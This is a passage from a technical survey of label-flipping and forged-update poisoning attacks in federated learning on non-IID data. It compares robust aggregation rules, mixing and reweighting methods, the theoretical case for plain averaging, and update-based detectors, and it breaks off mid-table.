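On CIFAR-10, skew alone lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, while label flipping lowered it by 1.9 points on IID data and 1.0 on skewed data. A researcher who compared only "IID with attack" and "skewed with attack" would have found a loss of 10.8 points and could easily have blamed the attack. The attack success rate matters more than overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of harm to a single class. The success rate nearly doubled with skew on MNIST but fell on CIFAR-10. When clients trained for several passes per round, it fell with skew on both datasets, from 25.5% to 20.6% and from 12.0% to 4.7%. On this evidence,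 skew does not reliably help label flippers get past a defence.

Uneven data is much more helpful to attackers who forge their updates. The MinMax attack keeps a forged update within the spread of the honest ones. On MNIST with single-step training, it reduced average accuracy to 87.2% on IID data and to 27.6% on skewed data.

Averages over many defences hide how differently the rules fail. Zhang and colleagues also report results for each rule separately, but only as averages over seven attacks they class as data poisoning. One is label flipping, and most of the others plant backdoors. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with single-step training.

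| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, skewed | Attack success, IID | Attack success, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.9% | 55.0% | 72.2% | 62.0% |
| Krum | 72.6% | 44.6% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.7% | 52.0% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.1% | 61.1% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75.1% | 69.5% | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Geometric median | 74.9% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 38.9% |

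Krum blocked the attacks at both levels of skew, but skew lowered its accuracy by 28 points, compared with 11 for plain averaging, because it discarded honest clients. The coordinate-wise median lost only about six points, but more than half of the attacks against it succeeded even on IID data, so skew cannot be the reason.

On MNIST, Krum's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 75.7% when the clients' data was skewed, and the attack success rate rose from 11.7% to 39.0%. Plain averaging lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, but most attacks against it succeeded.

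Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. That may be fair for backdoors and forged updates, but label flipping's average success rate of 7.4% on skewed CIFAR-10 is too low to support such a broad conclusion. Some defences also needed a lower learning rate on skewed data because their strict filtering slowed training, so some IID and skewed runs differ in learning rate as well as data.

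Erbani and colleagues varied the skew and the number of malicious clients independently. Their figures are averages over four rules (the two medians, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum) and five attacks, including label flipping. They also averaged accuracy over all of training, so the values are lower than the final accuracies would be.

| Dataset | α | 2 of 17 malicious | 4 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
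|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 69.4% | 60.4% | 41.4% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 63.9% | 48.1% | 32.2% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 51.9% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 12.0% |
| Purchase100 | 3 | 70.4% | 65.3% | 50.5% | 24.8% |
| Purchase100 | 1 | 67.9% | 58.0% | 37.1% | 8.0% |
| Purchase100 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 44.4% | 15.9% | 2.6% |

More skew lowers accuracy at every number of malicious clients and makes additional malicious clients more harmful. Increasing their number from two to four lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 9 points at α = 3 and by 15 points at α = 0.3. On Purchase100, the corresponding drops are 5 and 18 points. With eight malicious clients and the strongest skew, the CIFAR-10 model is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

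The averages also don't show how much accuracy varies between attacks. With four malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack left accuracy at 50.1% at α = 3, 22.2% at α = 1 and 17.7% at α = 0.3. That attack was often Mimic, in which Erbani and colleagues had all the malicious clients copy an outlying honest update that had many other honest updates around it. The copied update contains no false labels or forged values, which gives a rule no basis for rejecting it.

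## Reducing the differences between clients before aggregation

Robust rules fail on skewed data because honest updates lie too far apart. The server can therefore try to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed the problem with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They used non-IID MNIST data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. They explain that the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. (The test set must have been unbalanced too, since three digits out of ten equally common ones would give at most 30%.)

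### Bucketing

Their remedy adds two steps before the robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the $n$ updates at random and divides them into buckets of $s$ updates.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to the $n/s$ averages.

Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest updates by $s$, as long as the buckets contain no malicious updates. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of contaminated buckets can be up to $s$ times the share of malicious updates.

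Suppose ten clients each send one number. Four honest clients send −1, four send 1, and two malicious clients send 9. If the server randomly groups the clients into buckets of two and averages each bucket, the mean squared difference between honest values falls from 2.29 to 1.14. But the two malicious clients land in different buckets in eight of nine shuffles on average. Two of the five buckets are then contaminated, so the malicious clients affect 40% of the values being aggregated instead of 20%.

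The honest mean is 0, and the median of the ten original numbers is 1. After bucketing, the median is 1 in about 54% of shuffles and 0 in the rest, so the average error falls by nearly half. With a third malicious client, bucketing does more harm than good. Seven of the ten clients are still honest, but in two thirds of shuffles three of the five buckets are contaminated, and the attacker controls the median.

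Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set $s$ to $\delta_{\max}/\delta$, rounded down, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest malicious share that the rule tolerates. This share is just under 1/2 for the two medians and just under 1/4 for Krum. They prove that the expected squared error is then of order $\delta$ times the expected squared distance between honest updates. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound also grows with the number of parameters.

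Buckets of two are safe only below a malicious share of 25% with the medians and 12.5% with Krum. Li and colleagues' experiments had five malicious clients out of 20, which is exactly the 25% limit. At higher shares, the formula gives buckets of one client, so bucketing has no effect. Erbani and colleagues point out that this is the case in their runs with six or eight malicious clients out of 17.

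The guarantee also holds only on average over shuffles, and *Fixing by Mixing* argues that the randomness weakens protection in the worst case. Wang and colleagues tested bucketing on MNIST with 20 clients and forged updates. The robust rules tolerated at least six malicious clients without bucketing, but failed with more than four when it was used.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which *Fixing by Mixing* introduced in 2023, groups updates by distance instead of at random. For each update $x_i$, the server finds the $n-f$ closest updates, including $x_i$ itself, and replaces $x_i$ with their average:

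$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those closest updates. The server then applies a robust rule to all $n$ averages.

In the example with two malicious clients, each average covers eight numbers. The eight closest to any honest number are the honest ones, so all eight honest clients get 0. The two malicious clients get 2.5, and the median is 0, which is correct.

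A more careful attacker would send 2.9 instead of 9. The clients that sent 1 are then closer to the malicious numbers than to the −1s, so their averages include the malicious numbers. Four of the mixed values are 0 and six are 0.975, so the median is 0.975, which is almost as bad as without mixing.

The guarantee concerns κ, the factor in the bound on a rule's squared error. For Krum and the two medians, κ does not approach zero even when very few clients are malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing reduces κ for these rules to order $f/n$, which is the best possible order. The proof covers any malicious minority and, unlike the one for bucketing, does not depend on a lucky shuffle. If clients compute gradients on all their data, the squared length of the final gradient is then at most

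$$4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4L\,(Q_0 - Q^*)}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $Q_0$ is the honest clients' average loss at the start, $Q^*$ is its minimum, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Longer training removes the second term but not the first, which still grows with the heterogeneity ζ.

Although mixing achieves the best possible order, it does not always improve the bound. Wang and colleagues cite a condition under which it does, $\delta < \kappa/(8 + 9\kappa)$. The right-hand side is always below 1/9, and for the two medians the condition holds only up to a malicious share of about 9%.

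In practice, mixing can help at much higher shares of malicious clients. Wang and colleagues tested it on MNIST against forged updates, with half of the data sorted by label before being divided among 20 clients and the rest spread evenly. The robust rules alone lost accuracy once more than six clients were malicious, but mixing kept their accuracy high with as many as nine. With six malicious clients, mixing helped when up to 60% of the data was sorted, but the rules failed above 80%. The more honest clients' updates differ, the more likely their nearest neighbours are to include malicious ones.

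Mixing compares every pair of updates, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of clients. Otsuka and colleagues add that most methods of this kind assume every client takes part in every round.

### Weighting the training loss

Erbani and colleagues instead try to make honest updates alike during training. In their method, WoLA (2025), all clients receive the same target distribution over classes, $q$. Client $i$ then weights each example of class $c$ by

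$$\frac{q^c}{p_i^c}$$

where $p_i^c$ is the share of class $c$ in its own data. Suppose a client's data are one sixth dogs, one sixth flowers and two thirds frogs, and the target gives each class one third. Each dog or flower gets a weight of 2 and each frog a weight of 1/2, so the three classes contribute equally. With enough data, every client that holds all the classes sends nearly the same gradient.

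The weights also limit how much a label flipper can do, provided it follows the protocol and computes them from its false labels. A model poisoner can ignore them. Of the malicious client's 1,000 examples, 400 are real 8s and 400 are 5s relabelled as 8. Examples labelled 8 make up 80% of its data, so with a target of 0.1 per digit, each gets a weight of 1/8. The false 8s then have a total weight of 0.05 in the client's gradient instead of 0.4.

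A client cannot give weight to a class it doesn't hold. If each client holds a single class, weighting changes the length of each client's gradient but not its direction. Classes with very few examples are also a problem. A client with four images of the digit 1 among 1,000 examples has to give each of the four a weight of 25, so its update depends heavily on them.

The target can come from prior knowledge or from an agreement to favour certain classes. Clients can also report their class proportions, which reduces privacy somewhat and lets attackers submit false reports. In the worst such attack, every malicious client claims to hold only the rarest class. The server limits the effect by taking the geometric median of the reports.

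The table adds the new methods to the earlier averages for CIFAR-10 with 17 clients at the strongest skew (α = 0.3). Only one of the five attacks in these averages is label flipping, so the figures mostly reflect attacks that manipulate updates.

| Method | 2 malicious | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | 51.9% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 12.0% |
| Bucketing | 52.8% | 37.5% | 24.5% | 12.0% |
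| Mixing | 62.7% | 48.7% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Weighted loss | 62.5% | 54.0% | 38.9% | 20.3% |
| Weighted loss and mixing | 65.4% | 60.1% | 49.0% | 34.2% |
| The same, with false reports | 65.0% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 21.3% |

Weighting and mixing work best together, but if eight malicious clients lie about their class proportions, the gain from weighting disappears and the combination does slightly worse than mixing alone. On Purchase100, with the same skew and two malicious clients, weighting reached only 63.2%, compared with 69.6% for mixing. Many clients in that test probably lack some of the 100 classes, which would explain why weighting does worse.

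### ProDiGy: closeness and suspicious similarity

Attackers who cooperate can send nearly identical updates, which a rule based on distances may mistake for agreement among honest clients. ProDiGy, which Ergisi and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore gives each client $k$ two scores:

$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1} d_{k,i}}, \qquad s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

The first score is high for updates close to others. The term $d_{k,i}$ is the squared distance to the client's $i$-th closest neighbour, and the sum leaves out the $f-1$ closest and the $f$ farthest. With ten clients and $f = 3$, it covers the third to sixth closest. The second score is the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of $f$ updates, the client's own and its $f-1$ closest, divided by the length of their mean $\mu_k$. If three attackers send identical updates, their standard deviation is zero and so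 is their score.

The server multiplies the two scores, drops the $f$ clients with the lowest products, and averages the remaining updates, weighted by their products. Label flippers train separately on different data, so their updates are less likely to be suspiciously similar to each other. However, $f$ honest clients with nearly the same data can receive low scores.

Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious. They divided each class among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, and each client took ten local steps per round. The label flippers changed every label $y$ to $9-y$. The forged updates came from the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

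| Defence | Label flipping, no momentum | Label flipping, momentum | Forged, no momentum | Forged, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.8% | 55.2% | 14.5% | 23.6% |
| Mixing, coordinate-wise median | 58.0% | 61.4% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| Mixing, geometric median | 56.0% | 68.9% | 21.0% | 12.1% |
| Mixing, centred clipping | 61.8% | 69.1% | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| ProDiGy | 62.7% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 57.2% |

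ProDiGy beats every other defence by more than 30 points against this forged attack. Against label flipping, it leads by one point without momentum but trails by 11 points with momentum.

On FEMNIST, clients differ mainly in handwriting rather than in the classes they hold. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, and no momentum, ProDiGy and mixing with the coordinate-wise median both reached 83.9% accuracy against label flipping, compared with 67.8% for plain averaging. On label-skewed CIFAR-10, however, mixing with the same median and no momentum did not improve accuracy.

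ProDiGy's weakest results came against clients that reverse the sign of their honest update. On skewed CIFAR-10 with momentum and ten local steps, it reached 46.7% accuracy against this attack, while plain averaging reached 64.0%. ProDiGy also needs a good estimate of the number of malicious clients. Ergisi and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

### Truncated-quadratic aggregation

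Centred clipping shortens distant updates but still lets each one pull on the result. Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this can move the result away from the honest mean even if the server starts exactly there. Their alternative chooses the point $v$ that minimises the sum of a truncated-quadratic loss over all updates. For an update at distance $x$ from $v$, the loss is

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } x \le \tau \\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } x > \tau \end{cases}$$

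The loss is constant beyond the radius τ, so an update farther away than that has no effect. The server starts from some point, adds up the differences from that point to each update within the radius, divides the sum by $n$, and moves the point by the result. It then repeats these steps from the new point. It estimates the radius from medians, because the server does not know which clients are honest, and the exact value depends on this.

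The proven κ equals the one Wang and colleagues derive for centred clipping. When 25% of clients are malicious, it allows an error of 2.7 times the honest updates' root-mean-square distance from their mean, compared with 2.1 times for the trimmed mean, so only experiments could show an advantage.

The next table gives their accuracies under label flipping. "Skew" is the fraction of the data sorted by label before being divided. There were 20 clients for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10.

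| Rule | MNIST, skew 0.5, 25% malicious | MNIST, skew 0.7, 30% malicious | CIFAR-10, skew 0.4, 16% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 96.3% | 96.5% | 71.5% |
| Geometric median | 96.8% | 96.1% | 68.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.0% | 90.2% | 65.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.8% | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| Krum | 95.9% | 93.0% | 50.8% |
| Centred clipping (Huber form) | 97.2% | 91.2% | 67.1% |

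The new rule performs about as well as the geometric median on MNIST and nearly three points better on CIFAR-10. None of the rules in this comparison used mixing.

The gains are larger against forged updates. In the MNIST setting with skew 0.7, six clients sent the honest mean multiplied by −7. The truncated-quadratic rule reached 95.8%, compared with 88.0% for the geometric median, 15.5% for the trimmed mean and 9.2% for the coordinate-wise median. Under the same type of attack on CIFAR-10, the truncated-quadratic rule reached 68.2% and the geometric median 54.7%.

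### Classes held by one or two clients

Making updates more alike does not guarantee that aggregation will preserve the contribution of a rare class. In world A of the earlier example, eight honest clients send 0 and two that hold a rare class send 1, so the correct mean is 0.2.

With buckets of two, at most two of the five buckets contain a 1, so the median is 0. With mixing and $f = 2$, each 0 is averaged with seven other 0s and stays at 0. Each 1 falls to 0.25, and the median is again 0. The truncated-quadratic rule also returns 0, because its estimated radius excludes the 1s. If a third client held the class, every average under mixing would include at least one 1, and the median would rise to 0.125, but the correct mean would be 0.3.

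A class can disappear under mixing when no more than $f$ clients hold it, because mixing protects against label flipping by reducing the influence of up to $f$ distant clients, who could be flippers. This happens only if the clients holding the class are farther from the other clients than those clients are from one another.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. It has four groups of five honest clients, and only one group favours the digit 9. Plain averaging gives a pull towards class 9 of 0.122, and the table shows the pull under the coordinate-wise median.

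| Step before the median | Pull towards class 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 |
| Buckets of two | 0.122 in 52% of rounds, 0.0125 in the rest |
| Mixing with $f = 5$, the 9s' group farthest away | 0.0125 |
| Mixing with $f = 5$, all groups equally far apart | About 0.11 |

Ergisi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment gives some evidence about real networks. With α = 0.1 and ten clients, a typical class is about as concentrated as if two clients held it equally. Without an attack or momentum, and with ten local steps, accuracy was 75.3% for plain averaging, 77.1% for mixing with the coordinate-wise median, and 74.1% for mixing with Krum. Losing a whole class that plain averaging had learned would probably lower accuracy by several points, so mixing seems to have kept the classes there. Most clients in that experiment held different classes from one another, so few of them would have stood out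 as unusually distant. These overall accuracies do not show whether mixing would preserve a rare class held by two clients in an otherwise uniform federation, which is a harder case.

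## When plain averaging withstands flipped labels better

Robust rules guard against updates of any size. In softmax regression, however, flipped labels produce only gradients of bounded size, so each malicious client can shift a plain average by only a limited amount. Peng and colleagues (2024) used this bound to prove that plain averaging can have a smaller error than robust rules when honest clients hold very different data.

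### What each method's error depends on

Their analysis compares two distances from $\bar g$, the mean of the honest clients' gradients. The heterogeneity ξ is the largest distance from $\bar g$ to any honest client's gradient, and $A$ is the largest distance to any malicious client's gradient. Both are maxima over all possible model parameters.

With plain averaging, the error in one round comes only from the malicious clients, a set written $M$:

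$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} (g_i - \bar g)$$

The sum on the right has $\delta n$ terms, each of length at most $A$, so the average moves by at most $\delta A$. By definition, a ρ-robust rule errs by at most $\rho\xi$.

Peng and colleagues prove that the squares of these errors persist no matter how long training lasts. They measure the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, averaged over all rounds. This measure would approach zero if training settled at a point where the honest loss is flat.

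| Method | Lasting error |
|---|---|
| ρ-robust rule | Order $\rho^2 \xi^2$ |
| Plain averaging | Order $\delta^2 A^2$ |
| Lower limit | Order $\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$ |

The error bound for plain averaging depends on how harmful the false labels are but not on how much honest clients differ, while the reverse is true for a robust rule. On IID data, ξ is close to zero, which favours robust rules. As the skew grows, ξ rises, and plain averaging has the smaller bound once $A/\xi$ falls below $\rho/\delta$.

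The proof of the lower bound again uses two worlds that the server cannot tell apart. Their honest gradients differ by $\delta \min\{A, \xi\}$, so in at least one world the remaining gradient is at least half that long. The bound applies to any method whose result does not depend on which clients are honest, but not to a server with clean reference data, because those data could differ between the two worlds.

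The theorems assume that clients hold equal amounts of data and that all send momentum from single-step gradients in every round. They do not cover FedAvg with several local steps.

### Why the two distances are similar under extreme skew

Suppose ten clients, nine of them honest, each hold examples of a different digit. The untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and the digits' average feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

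Each honest client's gradient then lies 0.89 from the honest mean, and the malicious client's lies 1.00 from it. The malicious client's distance is the same whichever false label it uses. It would also be 1.00 with correct labels, because no honest client holds its digit. If all digits instead had the same average features, and the false label belonged to a digit that an honest client holds, both distances would be 0.94.

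The bounds that Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression with non-negative features limit how far apart the two distances can be when each honest client holds a class of its own. With $R$ honest clients, $K$ classes and a longest average feature vector of length $h_{\max}$, taken to be similar for honest and malicious clients, they are

$$\xi \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{R}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) h_{\max}, \qquad A \le 2\sqrt{K}\, h_{\max}$$

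The lower bound on ξ comes from the untrained model. In the output row for a client's own class, that client's gradient has the opposite sign to the other clients' gradients, so the difference cannot cancel.

For nine honest clients and ten classes, ξ is at least $0.8\,h_{\max}$ and $A$ is at most $6.3\,h_{\max}$. The proof therefore allows $A$ to be up to 7.9 times as large as ξ, although the measured values of the two were close.

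### The bounds in numbers

When $A$ and ξ are of the same order, the lasting error of plain averaging matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, whatever fraction of clients is malicious. The table sets $A = \xi = 1$ and ignores constant factors.

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 4.0 |
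| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | No guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When 10% of clients are malicious, the bounds for plain averaging, the trimmed mean and FABA differ by at most a factor of two. When 40% are malicious, the bound for the trimmed mean is 25 times the bound for plain averaging, and FABA has no guarantee because its proof holds only when less than a third of clients are malicious.

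The constants change these figures considerably. Both theorems multiply the squared error by 15, and each robust rule has its own constant inside ρ. For the trimmed mean, ρ also contains a factor that the order notation omits: the square root of the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. The next table gives the full lasting bounds for ten clients, again with $A = \xi = 1$.

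| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 19 | 3,240 |
| FABA | 1.2 | No guarantee |
| Centred clipping | 36 | 144 |
| Lower limit | 0.00125 | 0.02 |

The bound for plain averaging is 120 times the lower limit. The large values for the robust rules are partly due to loose proofs. The smaller ρ given earlier for the trimmed mean would reduce its bounds to 13 and 540. Plain averaging's advantage over FABA also depends on $A$ being close to ξ. If $A$ were 7.9 times as large, which the proof allows, the bound for plain averaging at δ = 0.1 would be 9.4, well above FABA's 1.2.

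The guarantee can even be too weak to rule out a useless model. In the example with digits at right angles, the untrained model's squared gradient is 0.1, already below the guaranteed 0.15. The theorems show how the errors grow with the share of malicious clients and the heterogeneity, but experiments are needed to determine which method gives the more accurate model.

### Experiments with one malicious client in ten

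Peng and colleagues trained three models with ten clients, one of them malicious. They compared plain averaging with the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, which groups clients by their output-layer gradients to detect label flipping. The baseline was plain averaging without an attack.

The malicious client used either the reversed remapping, from $b$ to $9-b$, or the model-dependent attack that picks the least likely class. The results for the two attacks were similar:

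| Model | IID | Dirichlet, α = 1 | One class per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | All near the baseline, averaging visibly lowest | FABA and LFighter best | Averaging best |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | All near the baseline | All near the baseline | Averaging best, trimmed mean fails |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | All near the baseline, except centred clipping under the model-dependent attack | Averaging, FABA and LFighter best | Averaging best, trimmed mean fails |

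Plain averaging beat every other method only when each client held a single class. It generally still did so when 20% or 30% of clients were malicious, far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered when they found plain averaging hard to poison in production systems.

No method reached the baseline in the one-class setting, and even a perfect detector would not have, because the malicious client held all the training examples of its digit. Excluding that client would leave the model with none, which limits accuracy to about 90% on a balanced test set.

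### Varying the skew and the share of false labels

A larger experiment with the two-layer network on MNIST covers the range between mild and extreme skew. Peng and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter α and the probability $p$ that the malicious client changed a label $b$ to $9-b$. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging minus that of the best of the other four methods, in percentage points. A positive value means plain averaging was best.

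| α | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | +0.0 | +1.1 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −11.2 |
| 0.05 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −1.9 | −8.1 |
| 0.03 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +4.8 | −10.8 |
| 0.01 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.8 | +3.2 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

Plain averaging was best in 21 of the 36 settings, but six of those had no false labels. In the last column, where the malicious client flipped all its labels, it was best only at the most extreme skew. At α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, it trailed FABA or LFighter by 8 to 11 points. The differences in the first two rows are too small to mean much, since the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between runs.

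The accuracies without false labels show what the robust rules cost on skewed data.

| Method | α = 0.01, no false labels | α = 0.01, all labels flipped | α = 0.1, all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.6% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Centred clipping | 91.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| LFighter | 86.8% | 81.6% | 94.5% |
| FABA | 86.8% | 77.3% | 94.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.1% | 72.6% | 80.5% |

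At α = 0.01, plain averaging lost 9.5 points to the attack, about as much as FABA. It ended with higher accuracy because it had not already lost accuracy to the skew. At α = 0.1, FABA and LFighter reached about 94% despite the attack, while plain averaging lost accuracy that a defence could have preserved. The honest clients must have held enough correct examples of every digit for the two defences to work.

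The defences sometimes worked better against a stronger attack. At α = 0.03, LFighter's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 94.0% when $p$ increased from 0.8 to 1, probably because a client with only false labels is easier to separate from the others. An attacker may therefore stay hidden better by flipping only some of its labels.

Peng and colleagues recommend plain averaging when the data are heterogeneous enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the heterogeneity. The grid supports this for partial flipping and for nearly complete separation of the classes. But a server cannot check the condition directly, because calculating $A$ and ξ requires knowing which clients are malicious.

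### What averaging does to the attacked class

When clients hold equal amounts of data and send one-step gradients, their plain average is the gradient on all the data combined, so the server in effect trains on one large dataset in which some labels are wrong. If the model cannot distinguish the mislabeled examples from the correctly labeled ones, it learns the label that most examples of a class carry.

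On IID data, one malicious client in ten corrupts at most 10% of each class, so correct labels remain the majority, but on skewed data the same client can hold more than half of a class. At α = 0.1, the accuracy of plain averaging stayed above 92% up to $p = 0.8$ and fell to 83.3% at $p = 1$. A sudden drop like this would occur if false labels became the majority for a digit or two.

The result at α = 0.01 also suggests that the model stopped recognizing one digit entirely. If a model with 94.6% accuracy began to misclassify every image of one of ten equally common digits and classified the rest as well as before, its accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 94.6% = 85.1%, which is what plain averaging reached. Confirming this explanation would require the accuracy for each digit, which Peng and colleagues do not report.

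With one class per client, the attack on the malicious client's digit should succeed almost completely under plain averaging. If that client labels all its 5s as 4s, no other client has any 5s to correct the model. The theorem does not count this harm because it concerns the average loss of the honest clients, and none of them holds a 5. Plain averaging can therefore have the smallest proven error and the highest overall accuracy even when the model mistakes 5s for 4s, as the attacker intended.

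The experiments also did not include the targeted attack that relabels only 5s as 8s. Under plain averaging, its effect on the 5s should depend mostly on the share of the federation's 5s that the malicious clients hold.

### Later evidence and stronger attacks

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where each client combines models from its neighbours. The lasting error of a weighted mean is still of order $\delta^2 A^2$, whatever the shape of the network. For robust rules, the error depends on the largest share of models from malicious clients in any set that an honest client combines. When one client in ten is malicious, that share can reach a third.

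The experiments used softmax regression on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. When each client held classes that no one else had, the weighted mean was best on two sparse networks and among the best on a well-connected one. When the skew was mild, FABA and a related rule called IOS did better on the well-connected network. In one of the sparse networks, honest clients could reach each other only through the malicious one. A robust rule that ignores that client cuts the network in two, whereas under averaging the client still passes on what it learned from its honest neighbours. This advantage does not apply to ordinary federated learning, where every client communicates directly with the server.

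Other experiments are less favourable to plain averaging. Plain averaging trailed the best mixing method by 3 points without momentum and by 14 with momentum in Ergisi and colleagues' label-flipping test on skewed CIFAR-10. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) tested plain averaging and several versions of Krum on SENTIMENT140, a collection of tweets with two sentiment labels. All the methods failed when malicious clients swapped the two labels and the data were non-IID.

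An attacker can also choose false labels more carefully instead of following a fixed rule. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their label selection to harm plain averaging, but it also reduced accuracy under the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. In the settings they tested, the damage approached that of the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which forges updates. This does not contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem, because $A$ covers every possible labelling. But carefully chosen labels may bring the actual error closer to the bound than flipping $b$ to $9-b$ does.

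The case for plain averaging fails if malicious clients can change more than labels. In the earlier example, five malicious clients out of twenty hold 3.46 and the rest hold 0, so the plain average is 0.87. If the five hold 346 instead, the average rises to 86.5, while the median remains 0. No finite $A$ covers such an attacker, whether it forges its update or invents the data used to compute it.

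The optimality result of Farhadkhani and colleagues favours robust rules because it assumes that malicious clients can replace all their data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also reports that Byzantine failures harm generalisation (performance on new data) more than data poisoning does. A server that uses plain averaging therefore has to be confident that malicious clients can change only their labels.

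## Finding flipped labels from the updates alone

A server without clean data can still look for flipped labels in the clients' updates. False labels mainly change two rows of a client's output layer, so the server can compare clients on those rows and ignore the millions of other parameters. Several detectors do this, and each relies on an assumption about how similar honest clients are.

### Projecting the updates onto principal components

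Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a detector in 2020 in which the server takes only the weights that feed the output for the suspected source class. The server then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the clients differ most, and places each client along the first few. It excludes clients that lie far from the majority. Jebreel and colleagues point out that the server must know the source class in advance or try every class in turn, and that the original tests covered only IID data and simple models.

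The method assumes that honest clients form one group and differ less from each other than from the flippers. Suppose a fraction δ of clients is malicious, and the vector $d$ leads from the average honest update to the average flipped one. The flippers then add

$$\delta(1-\delta)\,\lVert d \rVert^2$$

to the variance in the direction of $d$. The flip is visible in the projection only if this makes $d$ one of the directions with the most variance.

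Suppose honest updates have a variance of 1 in every direction, and flipping labels shifts an update by a vector $d$ of length 3. If 25% of clients are malicious, they add 1.69 to the variance along $d$, making it the direction with the most variance. A lone flipper among 50 clients adds only 0.18, which noise can easily hide. Skew in the clients' data can also hide a large group. If it raises the honest variance to 4 in two directions at right angles to $d$, a two-dimensional plot of the highest-variance directions will use those two as its axes and no longer show the shift, even with 25% of clients malicious.

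Li and colleagues tested PCA on Fashion-MNIST in 2023, with five of 20 clients relabelling T-shirts and trousers as bags. In their plots of the first three components, the honest clients stayed close together on IID data and the malicious ones lay clearly apart. At a skew of 0.9, the honest clients were also far from one another, and the malicious ones no longer stood out.

The test consists of plots without detection rates, and it has no plot of skewed data without an attack. The paper also doesn't specify which part of the update the authors projected, which can decide the outcome. Jebreel and colleagues made similar plots with 30% of clients malicious:

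| Data | Whole update | Output layer | Source and target rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID, 22,000 parameters | Separates | Separates | Separates |
| CIFAR-10, IID, 11 million parameters | Does not separate | Separates | Separates |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1, 11 million parameters | Does not separate | Hard to separate | Separates more clearly |

Li and colleagues' skew was much stronger than α = 1, so the two rows might not have been enough there either.

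### FoolsGold and clients that are too alike

FoolsGold, also from 2020, assumes the opposite, that flippers with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do, because honest clients hold different data. The server compares the clients' output-layer weights and lowers the learning rate of clients whose weights are too similar.

A simplified rule of this kind gives client $i$ the weight

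$$1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the updates of clients $i$ and $j$. The next table applies it to updates that point in different directions in a plane.

| Case | Honest directions | Honest weights | Flipped directions | Flipped weights |
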